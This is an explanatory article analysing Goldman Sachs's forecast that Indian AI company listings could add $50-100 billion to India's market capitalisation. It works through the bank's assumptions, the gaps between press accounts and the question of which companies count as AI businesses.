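# Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI listings could add $50 billion to $100 billion to India's stock market

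## What did Goldman Sachs forecast?

In October 2026 the American investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that Indian artificial intelligence companies could add $50 billion to $100 billion to the value of India's stock market over the next two to five years. The companies are still owned by founders, employees and private investors, and the increase would come from a good number of them selling shares to the public. Timothy Moe, the bank's chief Asia-Pacific equity strategist and co-head of its Asia macro research, set out the estimate in a research note dated 19 October. The Indian press reported it on 21 October.

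Goldman based its forecast on about 70 private AI companies that it considers at a middle or late stage of growth. It assumed that between 25 and 50 per cent of them will list within the period, and that those that do will be worth, on average, four times as much at listing as they are now.

Moe argues that the listings matter as much for their variety as for their size. In *India's AI boom could add up to $100 billion in market value* (2026), by the news agency IANS, he said they "could broaden India's listed AI universe" by bringing in kinds of company that the market has few of. In December, his colleague Sunil Koul, who covers emerging-market shares worldwide, named power equipment makers, data centre operators and chip-testing firms as the listed Indian companies that gain most from AI, but conceded that there are "not a lot of them" (IANS, *AI boom in India to benefit power equipment*,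 2026). Goldman has a separate basket of such shares, the India AI Enablers, and Business Today's *Waaree, Netweb, Tata Power, Sterlite Tech among 42 stocks* (2026) described its 42 members in September. Those companies are already listed, so they don't count towards the $50 billion to $100 billion.

Goldman does not appear to have put the October 2026 note on its public website, so this account relies on press reports. The bank does sometimes publish such work there, including *Indian Equities* (2021), which summarizes an earlier forecast about private Indian companies going public, and the full strategy paper, Moe's *Indian equities*. The closest thing to the original 2026 note is Rediff's *Indian AI Startups Could Add USD 100 Billion To Market Cap* (2026), a story from the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) that reproduces Goldman's central sentence. The note's date comes from Free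 Press Journal's *AI IPO Boom Could Add $100 Billion To Indian Stock Market*, which draws on a report in the newspaper Business Standard and is therefore one step further from the source.

### From private valuation to market capitalisation

A private company has no daily share price, so investors estimate its value from the most recent sale of its shares, usually a funding round in which a fund bought some. This money is called private equity funding. The term can mean buying whole mature businesses, but in reports of Goldman's note it includes investment in startups.

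Tamarind, an invented company, has 8 million shares. In its last funding round, a fund bought some of them at $12.50 each. Multiplying that price by all 8 million shares gives Tamarind a private valuation of $100 million. The fund paid for only some of the shares, but everyone else uses its price to value the rest until the next deal.

Two years later Tamarind holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. It sells 2 million new shares at $40 each, and the fund that invested early sells 500,000 of its own at the same price. The public pays $100 million in total, of which $80 million goes to Tamarind and $20 million to the fund. Both kinds of sale are common in IPOs. In a research paper on AI listings, Deutsche Bank (2026) says the reasons for an IPO include raising new funding, letting existing investors and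 employees cash out, and gaining credibility with customers and lawmakers.

Tamarind now has 10 million shares at $40 each, so its market capitalisation, the market's value for the whole company, is $400 million. That is four times its old private valuation of $100 million. This ratio is the valuation step-up, and Goldman assumes a step-up of 4. The bank calls this figure a weighted average, so some companies could do much better than fourfold and others much worse.

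On the day Tamarind lists, the total value of India's listed companies rises by $400 million, although the public has invested only a quarter of that. Of the $400 million, $100 million existed before the listing in private hands, $80 million is cash that Tamarind has just raised, and $220 million comes from the public valuing the business more highly than the fund did two years earlier. If the shares climb to $50 in their first week, the market capitalisation rises to $500 million, but Tamarind receives nothing more. Likewise, if the companies in Goldman's forecast list at four times their current private valuations, a quarter of what they "add" to the market is value that investors already assign to them today.

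Before an IPO, an Indian company must file an offer document with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the stock market regulator, which reviews it. Larger companies list on the mainboard, the main section of India's exchanges. Small ones can use the SME board, which has lighter rules.

### Why $100 billion of market value is not $100 billion raised

Goldman's upper figure of $100 billion is too large to be a plausible estimate of the money companies will raise through IPOs. The telecoms company Jio Platforms held its IPO in October 2026, and the consultancy Redseer (2026) had expected it to debut among India's ten most valuable listed companies. The shares on offer came to ₹30,213 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $3 billion, according to Free Press Journal. Raising $100 billion would take about thirty IPOs of that size from AI companies alone, or six a year for five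 years.

The money a company raises can be far less than its market capitalisation, as in the largest AI listing so far, that of the American company Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO surpasses SpaceX's fundraising record; AI valuation comes under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the offer price of $83 a share valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. The money raised was therefore roughly 7 per cent of the market capitalisation, a far smaller fraction than in the Tamarind example. Anthropic's co-founders also sold 23.6 million of their own shares, worth about $2 billion at that price, and the proceeds went to them, not to the company.

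Goldman forecasts both IPO proceeds and market capitalisation. In February 2026 its analysts forecast that American IPOs would raise a record $160 billion during the year, as reported in DealStreetAsia's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record $160b in 2026, says Goldman* (2026). That figure counts proceeds, the money buyers pay for the shares, while the Indian forecast counts market capitalisation. It would therefore be a mistake to compare $160 billion with $100 billion and conclude that Indian AI listings will approach the size of the whole American IPO market.

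Some of the coverage in India could cause the same confusion. The headline of *एआई आईपीओ* (2026), from the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, says in translation that $100 billion "will come" into the Indian stock market, which sounds like an inflow of cash. The summary under the headline correctly says that the listings "can add" $50 billion to $100 billion to the market's capitalisation.

### A conditional estimate

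Goldman worded its forecast cautiously. In the sentence that Rediff carried, the bank estimated that $50 billion to $100 billion "could be added to India's listed AI complex from prospective IPOs", assuming that a certain share of the companies lists and that they list at a certain multiple. None of the press accounts reports a probability for either condition.

The total could fall well below $50 billion if only a tenth of the companies list, or if they list at twice their present value instead of four times. Goldman's arithmetic would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would have been wrong. The bank worded its 2021 forecast more boldly, writing that it "expects" a robust supply of IPOs over the following 12 to 24 months, with the total value of Indian shares rising from $3.5 trillion to more than $5 trillion by 2024.

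News coverage dropped much of the forecast's caution. Rediff kept "could" in its headline but wrote below it that AI startups "are set to" boost India's market capitalisation. Free Press Journal kept "could" in its headline and opening sentence but wrote in its summary that Goldman "expects" the increase. All four outlets put $100 billion in the headline and left out $50 billion, though IANS wrote "up to".

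Two news accounts also present one of Goldman's assumptions as a conclusion, a subtler change that probably matters more. IANS wrote that Goldman's report "showed" that between 25 and 50 per cent of the companies could pursue IPOs, and Free Press Journal wrote that the bank "estimates" this share. In the sentence that PTI quoted, Goldman assumed the share to calculate a dollar figure. A reader of the other two accounts could reasonably think that the bank had studied each company and concluded that up to half of them were heading for the exchange. Goldman may have done some work like that, but it doesn't claim so in the quoted sentence.

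### Where the press accounts disagree

PTI, IANS and Free Press Journal agree on the forecast's range and period, its two assumptions, and a list of 84 companies with a combined value of about $55 billion, but they differ on some details.

The reports conflict most clearly on what the figure of 66 per cent measures. Goldman sorts the companies into three groups. Upstream companies supply power, chips, data centres and cloud computing, midstream companies build AI models and the tools for training them, and downstream companies apply AI in products. IANS reported that upstream companies could account for 66 per cent of the potential value of future AI listings. Free Press Journal gave 66 per cent as the upstream share of the number of listings, which would mean that about two of every three companies going public are upstream.

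IANS appears to be correct, based on Free Press Journal's own numbers. The newspaper reported 42 downstream and seven midstream companies, which leaves 35 of the 84 for the upstream group, and it gave a value for each group.

| Group | Companies | Share of the 84 | Present value | Share of the $55 billion | Percentage reported from Goldman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 35 (by subtraction) | 42% | $35 billion | 64% | 66% |
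| Midstream | 7 | 8% | $2 billion | 4% | 3% |
| Downstream | 42 | 50% | $18 billion | 33% | 31% |

The reported percentages lie within two or three points of the shares by value and nowhere near the shares by number. They could describe a count of listings only if upstream companies went public at a much higher rate than downstream ones, and nothing in the reports suggests that Goldman assumed so. The small gaps that remain may come from the companies Goldman left out of the estimate, or from different step-ups for different groups. (The 42 downstream companies, incidentally, have nothing to do with the 42 listed AI Enablers. The numbers just happen to match.)

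The accounts also give different but compatible descriptions of the growth in private funding. PTI reports that private equity investment in Indian AI startups rose from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $5 billion in 2025, while IANS and Free Press Journal report only that it has tripled since 2024. All three say AI's share of private equity investment in India has quadrupled to about a fifth. Rediff dates that share to 2026 but the $5 billion to 2025, so dividing the $5 billion by that share to estimate total private equity investment in India would mix two years.

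Goldman cited Stanford University's annual AI Index, which ranks India among the world's top six destinations for private AI funding and the top four for newly funded AI companies. IANS presented the ranking as Goldman's own finding, while Rediff and Free Press Journal both attributed it to Stanford.

The coverage repeatedly calls the companies that might list "startups", which is somewhat misleading. Goldman's term is "Private AI Contenders", and by value most of the group is upstream, a category that, according to IANS, includes power generation and transmission as well as data centres and chip design. The $55 billion is the value of all 84 contenders, but the assumption about listings applies only to the about 70 at a middle or late stage, and none of the three accounts gives a separate value for those 70.

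## How is the range calculated?

Goldman's estimate comes from multiplying three numbers:

**Added market value = present value of the eligible companies × share of them that list × step-up**

The range can be approximated from $55 billion, Goldman's value for all 84 Private AI Contenders. If companies making up a quarter of that value list at four times their present valuation, the market gains $55 billion × 0.25 × 4, or $55 billion. If companies making up half of it list at the same multiple, the market gains $110 billion. Both results are 10% above the published $50 billion and $100 billion, probably because Goldman's assumption about listings covers only about 70 of the 84 companies.

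### What the 70 companies are worth

The published range implies that those 70 companies are worth about $50 billion, since dividing $50 billion by 0.25 × 4 and dividing $100 billion by 0.5 × 4 both give that figure. This is an inference from rounded numbers, as Goldman called its range approximate, according to Rediff. If it is right, the 14 or so companies left out are worth about $5 billion together, or $360 million each. That is a lot for early-stage companies, so the 70 may be worth a little more than $50 billion.

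The starting value is unlikely to be as high as $55 billion, though. If Goldman used the same listing share and the same step-up for every group, upstream companies must make up 66 per cent of the starting value, the same share that IANS reported for the forecast. The upstream contenders together are worth about $35 billion, which is 66 per cent of $53 billion, so the starting value can't be much more than that. A starting value of $50 billion is within this limit.

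With that base, the average company is worth about $0.7 billion now and would be worth $2.9 billion at listing. If 25 to 50 per cent of the 70 companies listed, there would be 18 to 35 AI listings, or four to seven a year over five years. Over two years, there would be nine to 18 a year, but this calculation does not cover whether India's listing rules and the companies' finances would allow that many.

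### The step-up is the same at both ends

The table applies the formula to a base of $50 billion. It includes a case in which only a tenth of the companies list.

| Step-up | Average company at listing | 10% list | 25% list | 50% list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.7 billion | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 4 | $2.9 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

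Goldman's range is the last two figures of the bottom row. The upper figure is double the lower one only because twice as many companies list. The range doesn't allow for error in the step-up. If the companies list at twice their present value, half of them have to go public to reach the bottom of the range, and if they list at their present value, all 70 have to. The step-up could also be higher than assumed. At a step-up of 6, the same listings would add $75 billion to $150 billion.

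Even a step-up of 1 adds something, because the companies' existing value still moves onto the stock exchange.

Goldman's 2021 forecast used the same kind of calculation with a far smaller multiplier. The bank counted about 150 private companies worth more than $550 billion in total. Companies that had announced listing plans or that the government was likely to sell made up about $120 billion of this. The bank assumed that these would all list, along with about half of the others, and that the shares would trade 15 per cent above their offer price. Adding half of the remaining $430 billion to the $120 billion gives $335 billion, and a 15 per cent increase brings that to $385 billion, close to the "nearly US$400bn" that Goldman published. A fourfold step-up instead of 15 per cent would have produced about $1.3 trillion, more than a third of the value of the Indian market at the time.

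The two multipliers measure different things, so the newer one isn't necessarily wrong. The 15 per cent premium used in 2021 was the average jump in price when Indian IPOs started trading, based on listings since 2004. The fourfold step-up covers all changes in a company's value between now and its listing, including years of growth that the 2021 calculation left out. Replacing the step-up with the 2021 premium, however, would reduce the 2026 forecast to between $14 billion and $29 billion. In 2021 Goldman published a table showing how its total changed with both the share of companies listing and the premium, but press accounts of the 2026 note give a single step-up.

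### A fourfold rise as annual growth

Time appears nowhere in the formula. Goldman gives a period of two to five years, but a listing adds the same amount in the calculation whether it happens in 2028 or 2031. For the company, the difference is large:

| Years until listing | Annual growth needed to reach four times the present value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 32% |

The 32 per cent growth rate in the last row is the easiest to believe, but it applies only to companies that wait the full five years to list. A company growing at that rate that lists after two years will be worth only 1.7 times its present value. If equal numbers of similar companies listed after two, three, four and five years, all growing at the same rate, they would have to grow about 45 per cent a year for their step-ups to average 4. The average could still reach 4 with slower growth if most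 of the listings came late, or if the fastest-growing companies listed first.

### A share of companies or a share of value

Goldman refers to 25 to 50 per cent of the companies, but the formula uses 25 to 50 per cent of their combined value. These shares are equal only if the companies that list are, on average, as valuable as those that don't.

The 70 contenders vary a good deal in size. Based on group totals reported by Free Press Journal, the average upstream company is worth about $1 billion, the average downstream company $430 million and the average midstream company $290 million. If half of the 70 listed at a step-up of 4, they would add $140 billion if all 35 were average-sized upstream companies, but $60 billion if all were average-sized downstream companies.

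Differences in value within a group could matter more. Suppose five of the 70 companies are worth $5 billion each, together half of the total, and the other 65 share the remaining $25 billion. If 18 companies list, including those five, they add about $120 billion, which is more than Goldman's upper figure from only about a quarter of the companies. Without any of the five, 18 listings add about $28 billion.

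These numbers are invented, but Indian AI funding can be at least as lopsided. Das (2026), in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, cites figures from the data company Tracxn showing that the model developer Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million raised in 2026 by startups that build AI for Indian languages. Funding is a different measure from value, and this field is much narrower than Goldman's, but in a field this lopsided, whether the leader lists matters far more than how many of the others do.

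Goldman's "weighted average" presumably weights each company's step-up in value by the company's size. Suppose a $1 billion company lists at six times its earlier value and a $100 million company lists at twice its earlier value. The simple average of the two step-ups is 4, but the companies' combined value has risen from $1.1 billion to $6.2 billion, a step-up of 5.6. Weighting by size gives the correct 5.6. The share of companies that list needs a separate correction.

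The forecast could be too low or too high. In 2021 Goldman thought that firms with at least $100 million in annual revenue were more likely to consider listing. If larger AI companies do list first, the quarter of companies that list will hold more than a quarter of the value, and the forecast will be too low. But if one or two of the largest stay private, the forecast could easily be too high.

### New money

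A company's value also rises when investors put money into it, even if no one has made a profit. If Tamarind, the invented company, had sold 8 million new shares at the old price of $12.50, doubling its total, it would have raised $100 million. Its valuation would have doubled to $200 million, but each share would still have been worth $12.50.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in an IPO. Tamarind's step-up was 4, but its share price rose only 3.2 times, from $12.50 to $40. The difference comes from the $80 million of new money. So an early investor who expected a fourfold return would be disappointed even if Goldman's step-up proved exactly right.

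A company can also use the money to pay off debt, which raises its market capitalisation without changing the underlying business. Jio Platforms planned to spend ₹27,500 crore (nearly $3 billion) of its IPO proceeds on repaying a subsidiary's loans early, according to The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026).

At the current pace of funding, new money probably distorts the overall forecast only slightly. IANS reported that the 84 contenders have taken nearly 40 per cent of the private capital raised by Indian AI companies since 2025. Applied to the $5 billion invested in 2025, that share is about $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years, while a fourfold increase in the whole $50 billion base would add $150 billion. The money raised at listing can also be small. Jio's IPO was equal to only 2.4 per cent of its market capitalisation when trading began, based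 on figures in *Jio Shares Lists At 21% Premium; Market Cap Hits ₹12.5 Lakh Crore* (Kumar, 2026). The distortion would grow if funding kept rising as fast as it did in 2025, when it tripled. Upstream companies may need a great deal of new capital before they list, because data centres and power plants are expensive to build.

### Companies that listed groups already own

The last problem is double counting. Many Indian businesses belong to groups whose parent company is already listed, and the parent's share price at least partly reflects the value of its subsidiaries. When a subsidiary lists separately, the market total includes both its full value and the value of the parent's stake in it.

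India's official totals do not remove the overlap. The *Methodology for Estimating All India Market Capitalisation* from BSE, one of the country's main stock exchanges, multiplies each company's share price by its total number of shares and adds up the results. It counts a company only once if its shares trade on several exchanges, but it does not deduct shares that one listed company owns in another.

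Jio's listing in October 2026 is a very large example. Its parent, Reliance Industries, was already India's most valuable listed company, worth ₹16.55 lakh crore (a lakh crore is a trillion), or roughly $170 billion, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Jio Platforms IPO* (2026). Reliance owned 66.43 per cent of Jio before the IPO. Jio ended its first day of trading worth more than ₹13 lakh crore (roughly $135 billion), which took the Reliance group's combined market value past ₹30 lakh crore (roughly $310 billion), according to MK's *Jio Platforms ends debut 27% up, m-cap tops Rs 13 lakh crore* (2026).

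Reliance owned about two-thirds of Jio before the listing and kept most of that stake afterwards. The combined figure therefore counts about ₹8.5 lakh crore (roughly $90 billion) of Jio's value twice, once under Jio and once under Reliance, so its near-doubling in two weeks overstates how much the group's businesses gained in value. Only the remaining third or so of Jio, held by outside investors such as Meta and Google and by the new public shareholders, was not already inside a listed Indian company.

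A listed parent's market value rarely includes the full value of a subsidiary, because investors often value a parent at less than the sum of its parts. Parikh (2023), in *Tax Neutral Delisting Through Demerger*, describes this holding company discount as significant in India and notes that a parent's market capitalisation may not fully capture a subsidiary's value. Suppose a listed group owns 80 per cent of a data centre company that lists at $2.9 billion. The group's stake is worth $2.3 billion, but if investors apply a 30 per cent discount, it accounts for only $1.6 billion of the parent's market value. The listing adds $2.9 billion to the market total, of which $1.3 billion was not already counted.

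How far this affects Goldman's range depends on how many of the contenders have listed parents. Group structures are common in India. In a preliminary study published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, each of the country's 500 largest listed companies had at least one subsidiary, holding company or associate. Among the contenders, upstream businesses such as power generation and data centres seem most likely to belong to a large group, and they account for most of the value. If listed parents' share prices already included a fifth of the new companies' value at listing, the listings would add $40 billion to $80 billion to the market.

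Goldman's wording partly avoids this double counting, because the bank wrote of value added to India's "listed AI complex". A data centre company that separates from a cement or telecoms group adds its full value to that complex, provided the parent was not already counted as an AI company. The double counting matters when news reports describe the same figure as an increase in the value of the whole Indian stock market, because the parent's market value already included the data centre business.

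## Which companies are counted, and what makes them AI companies?

Businesses that supply AI developers with electricity, chips and computing power account for nearly two-thirds of the value of the 84 private companies on Goldman's list, while companies that build AI models account for less than a twentieth. The table combines figures from Free Press Journal with the activities that the newspaper and IANS listed. The last column gives each group's share of the potential value of future listings.

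| Group | What the companies do | Companies | Present value | Average company | Share of future listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Power generation and transmission, chip design and supply, quantum computing, data centres, cloud services, data management | 35 (by subtraction) | $35 billion | $1 billion | 66% |
| Midstream | AI models, systems for training them, technology for operating them | 7 | $2 billion | $290 million | 3% |
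| Downstream | AI products for healthcare, finance, robotics, cybersecurity, defence, business software and online commerce | 42 | $18 billion | $430 million | 31% |

### From the power plant to the app

To make a large AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. The chips sit in a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity and removes their heat. Developers without their own chips rent them from a cloud company. After training, the model still needs chips and power to answer each question. Goldman places all these suppliers upstream. It also puts quantum computing there, which fits oddly because developers train today's AI models on conventional chips.

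Midstream companies build the models, and downstream companies use them in products, such as programs that check medical scans for tumours or bank payments for fraud. A downstream company doesn't need its own model, since it can rent one from a developer anywhere in the world. That probably helps explain why Goldman found 42 downstream companies in India and only seven midstream ones.

The seven midstream companies are tiny by international standards. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its IPO is 750 times their combined value. Two Goldman executives had already described this weakness. Samtani and Lee (2025), in *AI Will Define the Next Era*, wrote that India's role in AI research remains limited, and that only a tiny share of the world's PhD-level AI researchers are Indian. They saw India's strength in deployment, meaning the use of AI in businesses and public services. (Their essay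 came from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which is separate from the bank's research department.)

The downstream group is worth only about half as much as the upstream group, which is surprising if deployment is India's strength. Part of the reason may be that many companies that deploy AI on a large scale are not startups. Samtani and Lee put India's IT and business services industry at about $250 billion, and its largest firms went public long ago, so they can't appear on a list of private companies. Infrastructure companies also need far more capital than software companies, which tends to make them bigger by the time they reach a middle or late stage.

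The mix of companies on a list of AI businesses depends on which kinds are eligible. In March, the diaspora organisation Indiaspora (2026) profiled 100 Indian AI startups. Pari Natarajan, who heads the consultancy Zinnov, wrote in the foreword that the application layer, roughly Goldman's downstream group, "may dominate today". Downstream companies make up half of Goldman's list by number but only a third by value, because the list also includes power and data centre businesses.

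### Five companies as illustrations

IANS and Free Press Journal describe the 84 companies by industry but don't name them. The five companies below are illustrations and are not taken from Goldman's list. All five were still private as of the latest reports.

**Sarvam**, based in Bengaluru, is the clearest midstream example. Earlier this year it released two open-source models trained from scratch in India, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*. The larger has 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and the smaller has 30 billion and runs on consumer hardware. In June, Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 billion, after it had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million.

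The listed IT company HCLTech paid $150 million of this for a 10.46 per cent stake, according to the investment platform Share.Market, which cites a stock exchange filing. That price values all of Sarvam at about $1.43 billion. Adding the $66 million that Sarvam still had to raise gives $1.5 billion, so the headline valuation appears to include money not yet raised. The full $300 million would be a fifth of that valuation.

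Sarvam's revenue is small but growing quickly. Share.Market reports no revenue in the financial year 2024, ₹1.5 crore in 2025 and an unaudited ₹45.1 crore (about $4.7 million) in 2026. Investors valued the company at more than 300 times its 2026 revenue. In November Sarvam appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former managing director of Google Cloud India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) said the bigger test was turning the company's research into a sustainable global business.

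Sarvam is probably one of Goldman's seven midstream companies. If so, it accounts for about three-quarters of the group's $2 billion, and the other six are worth roughly $80 million each, far below the group's average of $290 million. The three groups also overlap, since Sarvam both develops infrastructure for training and running models and sells AI services to businesses and governments.

**Neysa**, a Mumbai company that runs an AI cloud service for businesses and government bodies, would fit upstream. NDTV reported in February that the American investment firm Blackstone had agreed to back Neysa's expansion of computing capacity in India. Customers come to Neysa for AI computing, so it has a much stronger claim to being an AI company than a power generator does.

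**Emergent** would be a downstream company. According to NDTV, its users describe an app in ordinary language, and its software builds the screens, writes the code that runs behind them and puts the app online. The product could not exist without AI models.

**InMobi** is less clearly an AI company, because advertising platforms existed before the current AI boom and much of its business could be described without mentioning AI. It sells mobile advertising and uses AI to decide which ads to recommend. Its Glance service chooses videos, news and shopping offers for smartphone lock screens. The data company PrivateCircle puts InMobi's revenue at ₹464 crore in the financial year 2024 (about $49 million at the mid-2026 exchange rate), down from ₹590 crore the year before. That was still about ten times what Sarvam reported two years later.

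**Transline Technologies** works in surveillance and biometric identification, the recognition of people by physical features such as their faces. Business Today's *AI push puts tech companies in IPO spotlight* (2026) counts its proposed listing among India's AI-linked IPOs. Software that recognises faces in video is AI, but a surveillance business may also sell a lot of cameras, cables and ordinary IT equipment, which are not.

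### Should a power company count?

Using AI can't be enough to make a business an AI company, because almost every large organisation would qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business in 2025. A stricter test is whether customers would still buy the product if AI did not exist. Emergent would have no product to sell, while InMobi would probably carry on with cruder recommendations. A power generator would still sell electricity, though perhaps less of it.

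The argument for counting power and data centre companies is that AI is driving their orders. In IANS's *Power equipment, data centres and semiconductor firms among India's top AI beneficiaries* (2026), Goldman's Sunil Koul cited strong earnings growth to support his choice of power equipment, data centres and chip testing. Earnings growth is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but Koul was speaking about listed companies, and the private ones on Goldman's list may be less profitable.

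ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* reports that Microsoft and Amazon committed a combined $52.5 billion to AI infrastructure and operations in India within a year. Stanford's report lists $17.5 billion from Microsoft for AI infrastructure and more than $35 billion from Amazon by 2030 for AI and logistics, so two-thirds of the total comes from a plan that is not only for AI. Microsoft and Amazon may also build many of their own data centres. Indian data centre companies could then face new competitors instead of gaining customers, while makers of power equipment would benefit whoever builds the centres.

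AI can also matter more to a supplier than current sales suggest, because investors pay a high price for growth. Suppose a maker of transformers, the devices that change the voltage of electricity, sells $100 million of equipment this year, including $20 million to AI data centres. If its AI sales double every year for three years and its other sales grow by 5 per cent a year, it will end up selling $160 million of equipment a year to AI data centres and $93 million to everyone else. AI accounts for a fifth of its sales today but would account for more than 90 per cent of its growth over those three years.

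The argument against counting such companies is that they could grow and go public without any increase in AI demand. Homes, factories and railways need electricity whether or not anyone trains an AI model, and data centres also store bank records, films and government files. If the transformer maker's sales to AI data centres stayed at $20 million, growth in the other $80 million would still bring its total sales to about $113 million after three years. It might well go public too, and Goldman's method would then attribute its whole market capitalisation to AI, although AI had contributed nothing to its growth.

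An investor looking for shares that will rise with AI spending has good reason to include the transformer maker, but someone asking whether India is producing valuable AI technology should probably leave it out, since a country can have a thriving power industry and no AI models. Goldman's list suits the investor much better, but news reports that describe the whole $50 billion to $100 billion as the value of AI startups encourage readers to treat the forecast as a measure of India's AI technology.

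Knowing how much of each company's revenue comes from AI would help, but Indian companies rarely disclose this. According to Business Today's *Waaree, Netweb, Tata Power, Sterlite Tech among 42 stocks* (2026), Goldman found few hard figures on AI revenue and investment, even among listed companies, and learned more from what managers said on investor calls. Managers have a reason to mention AI when investors are keen on it. Private companies publish less than listed ones, so deciding which of them to count must involve considerable judgement.

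### The forecast without the upstream group

If upstream companies provide 66 per cent of the forecast value, they account for $33 billion to $66 billion of it. Leaving them out reduces the forecast to between $17 billion and $34 billion. Starting from the companies' present value gives a similar answer. The midstream and downstream groups are worth $20 billion together. Four times that is $80 billion, and a quarter to a half of $80 billion is $20 billion to $40 billion. This result is a little higher because it includes early-stage companies, which Goldman left out.

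A compromise is to count only part of the upstream value. The table shows the forecast for several possible shares.

| Share of upstream value attributed to AI | Value added by AI listings |
|---|---|
| None | $17 billion to $34 billion |
| 25% | $25 billion to $50 billion |
| 50% | $34 billion to $67 billion |
| 75% | $42 billion to $84 billion |
| All (Goldman's forecast) | $50 billion to $100 billion |

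If AI accounts for only a quarter of the upstream value, the top of the range falls to about $50 billion, the bottom of Goldman's own range. The right share is unknown, partly because IANS and Free Press Journal don't break down the $35 billion by power, chips, data centres and cloud services. It would be close to 100 per cent if the group were mostly AI cloud companies like Neysa, but might be less than 25 per cent if electricity generators dominated.

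These calculations keep Goldman's other assumptions, including the same fourfold step-up for every company. They also treat a company's AI value as separable from the rest of its value, which is harder to do for an actual business than in a table. The transformer maker, for example, has one factory and uses the same machines for both kinds of customer.

### How much money is going into Indian AI?

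The definition also affects the funding figures. AI's share of Indian private equity investment rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2026, according to Rediff.

Those percentages roughly fit Goldman's dollar figures. If the $1.6 billion invested in AI startups in 2024 was 5 per cent of the total, investors put about $32 billion into Indian private companies that year. If the total was the same in 2025, the $5 billion invested in AI startups that year was about 16 per cent of it. A share of 20 per cent in 2026 suggests that AI funding has kept growing faster than the rest, unless the total has fallen. Some of the increase may come from companies that started to describe themselves as AI businesses once investors began to favour such businesses.

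Other organisations count much less investment than Goldman does. Stanford's report, which uses data from the research company Quid, puts private investment in Indian AI at $4.1 billion in 2025. The data company CB Insights found $1.34 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the world total, according to the brokerage Angel One's *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026). Goldman's figure is nearly four times the CB Insights figure.

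Part of the gap comes from general differences in method. Quid's global total was $344.7 billion, about one and a half times CB Insights's $225.8 billion. For India, though, Quid's figure is three times as high. The choice of definition seems to matter more for Indian companies than usual, which a large number of borderline cases would explain. A claim that AI funding tripled is safer than any dollar amount, provided the same organisation counted both years using the same method.

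Goldman's 84 companies have received nearly 40 per cent of the private capital invested in Indian AI since the start of 2025, so more than 60 per cent has gone to companies not on its list. Many of those are probably too young or too small to be included, but AI companies can grow quickly. Sarvam, founded in July 2023, reached a $1.5 billion valuation in less than three years. A few companies that Goldman has not counted could therefore grow enough to list within the five-year forecast period, which would push the total above the bank's estimate.

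### India's place in the world rankings

Goldman's claim about India's world ranking is correct. India came sixth in Stanford's report for private AI investment in 2025 and fourth for the number of newly funded AI companies.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 161 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 172 |
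| France | $4.4 billion | 84 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 79 |
| India | $4.1 billion | 108 |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | 92 |

Indian companies received 1.2 per cent of worldwide investment in AI companies. American companies received 70 times as much, or about $282 billion more, and Chinese companies received three times as much, or $8.3 billion more.

Below China and the United Kingdom, countries are close enough in funding that a single deal can change their order. An extra $300 million, the size of Sarvam's planned funding round, would have moved India past Canada and France into fourth place, while $300 million less would have put it behind Germany. India's fourth place by number of newly funded companies is more secure, with 16 more than Germany and 53 fewer than China.

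India looks weaker over a longer period. Its AI companies have attracted $15.4 billion since 2013, which ranks eighth among countries, and it ranks seventh for newly funded AI companies, with 542. More than a quarter of the money arrived in 2025. That fits Goldman's account of a recent surge, but it also means much of the investment has had little time to produce revenue or profits.

The comparison with China is less reliable than the one with the United States. Stanford's figures cover private investment and leave out Chinese government guidance funds, state-run funds with both commercial and political aims. Researchers estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so the real gap between China and India is probably much wider than $8.3 billion.

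## Why did Goldman make this forecast, and does it have an interest in it?

Goldman's forecast about private companies was part of its argument against a view held by many investors, that Indian shares are an "anti-AI" investment that misses the AI boom and may even suffer from it. The bank spent much of September and October 2026 disputing that view. It also earns fees from taking Indian companies public, so it would benefit if the forecast came true.

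### The "anti-AI" label

Indian shares gained less than 2 per cent in the 20 months to August 2026, one of the weakest performances in the world, according to Business Standard's *India's 'anti-AI' tag challenged as 42 AI enablers surge 60%* (2026). The newspaper notes that AI companies make up far less of India's main indices than of those in South Korea, Taiwan, China and Japan. The Nifty 50, an index of 50 of India's largest listed companies, is 36 per cent financial companies, 9.5 per cent oil and gas companies and 8.5 per cent information technology (IT) companies. The market has no equivalent of Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, or of South Korea's memory chip producers.

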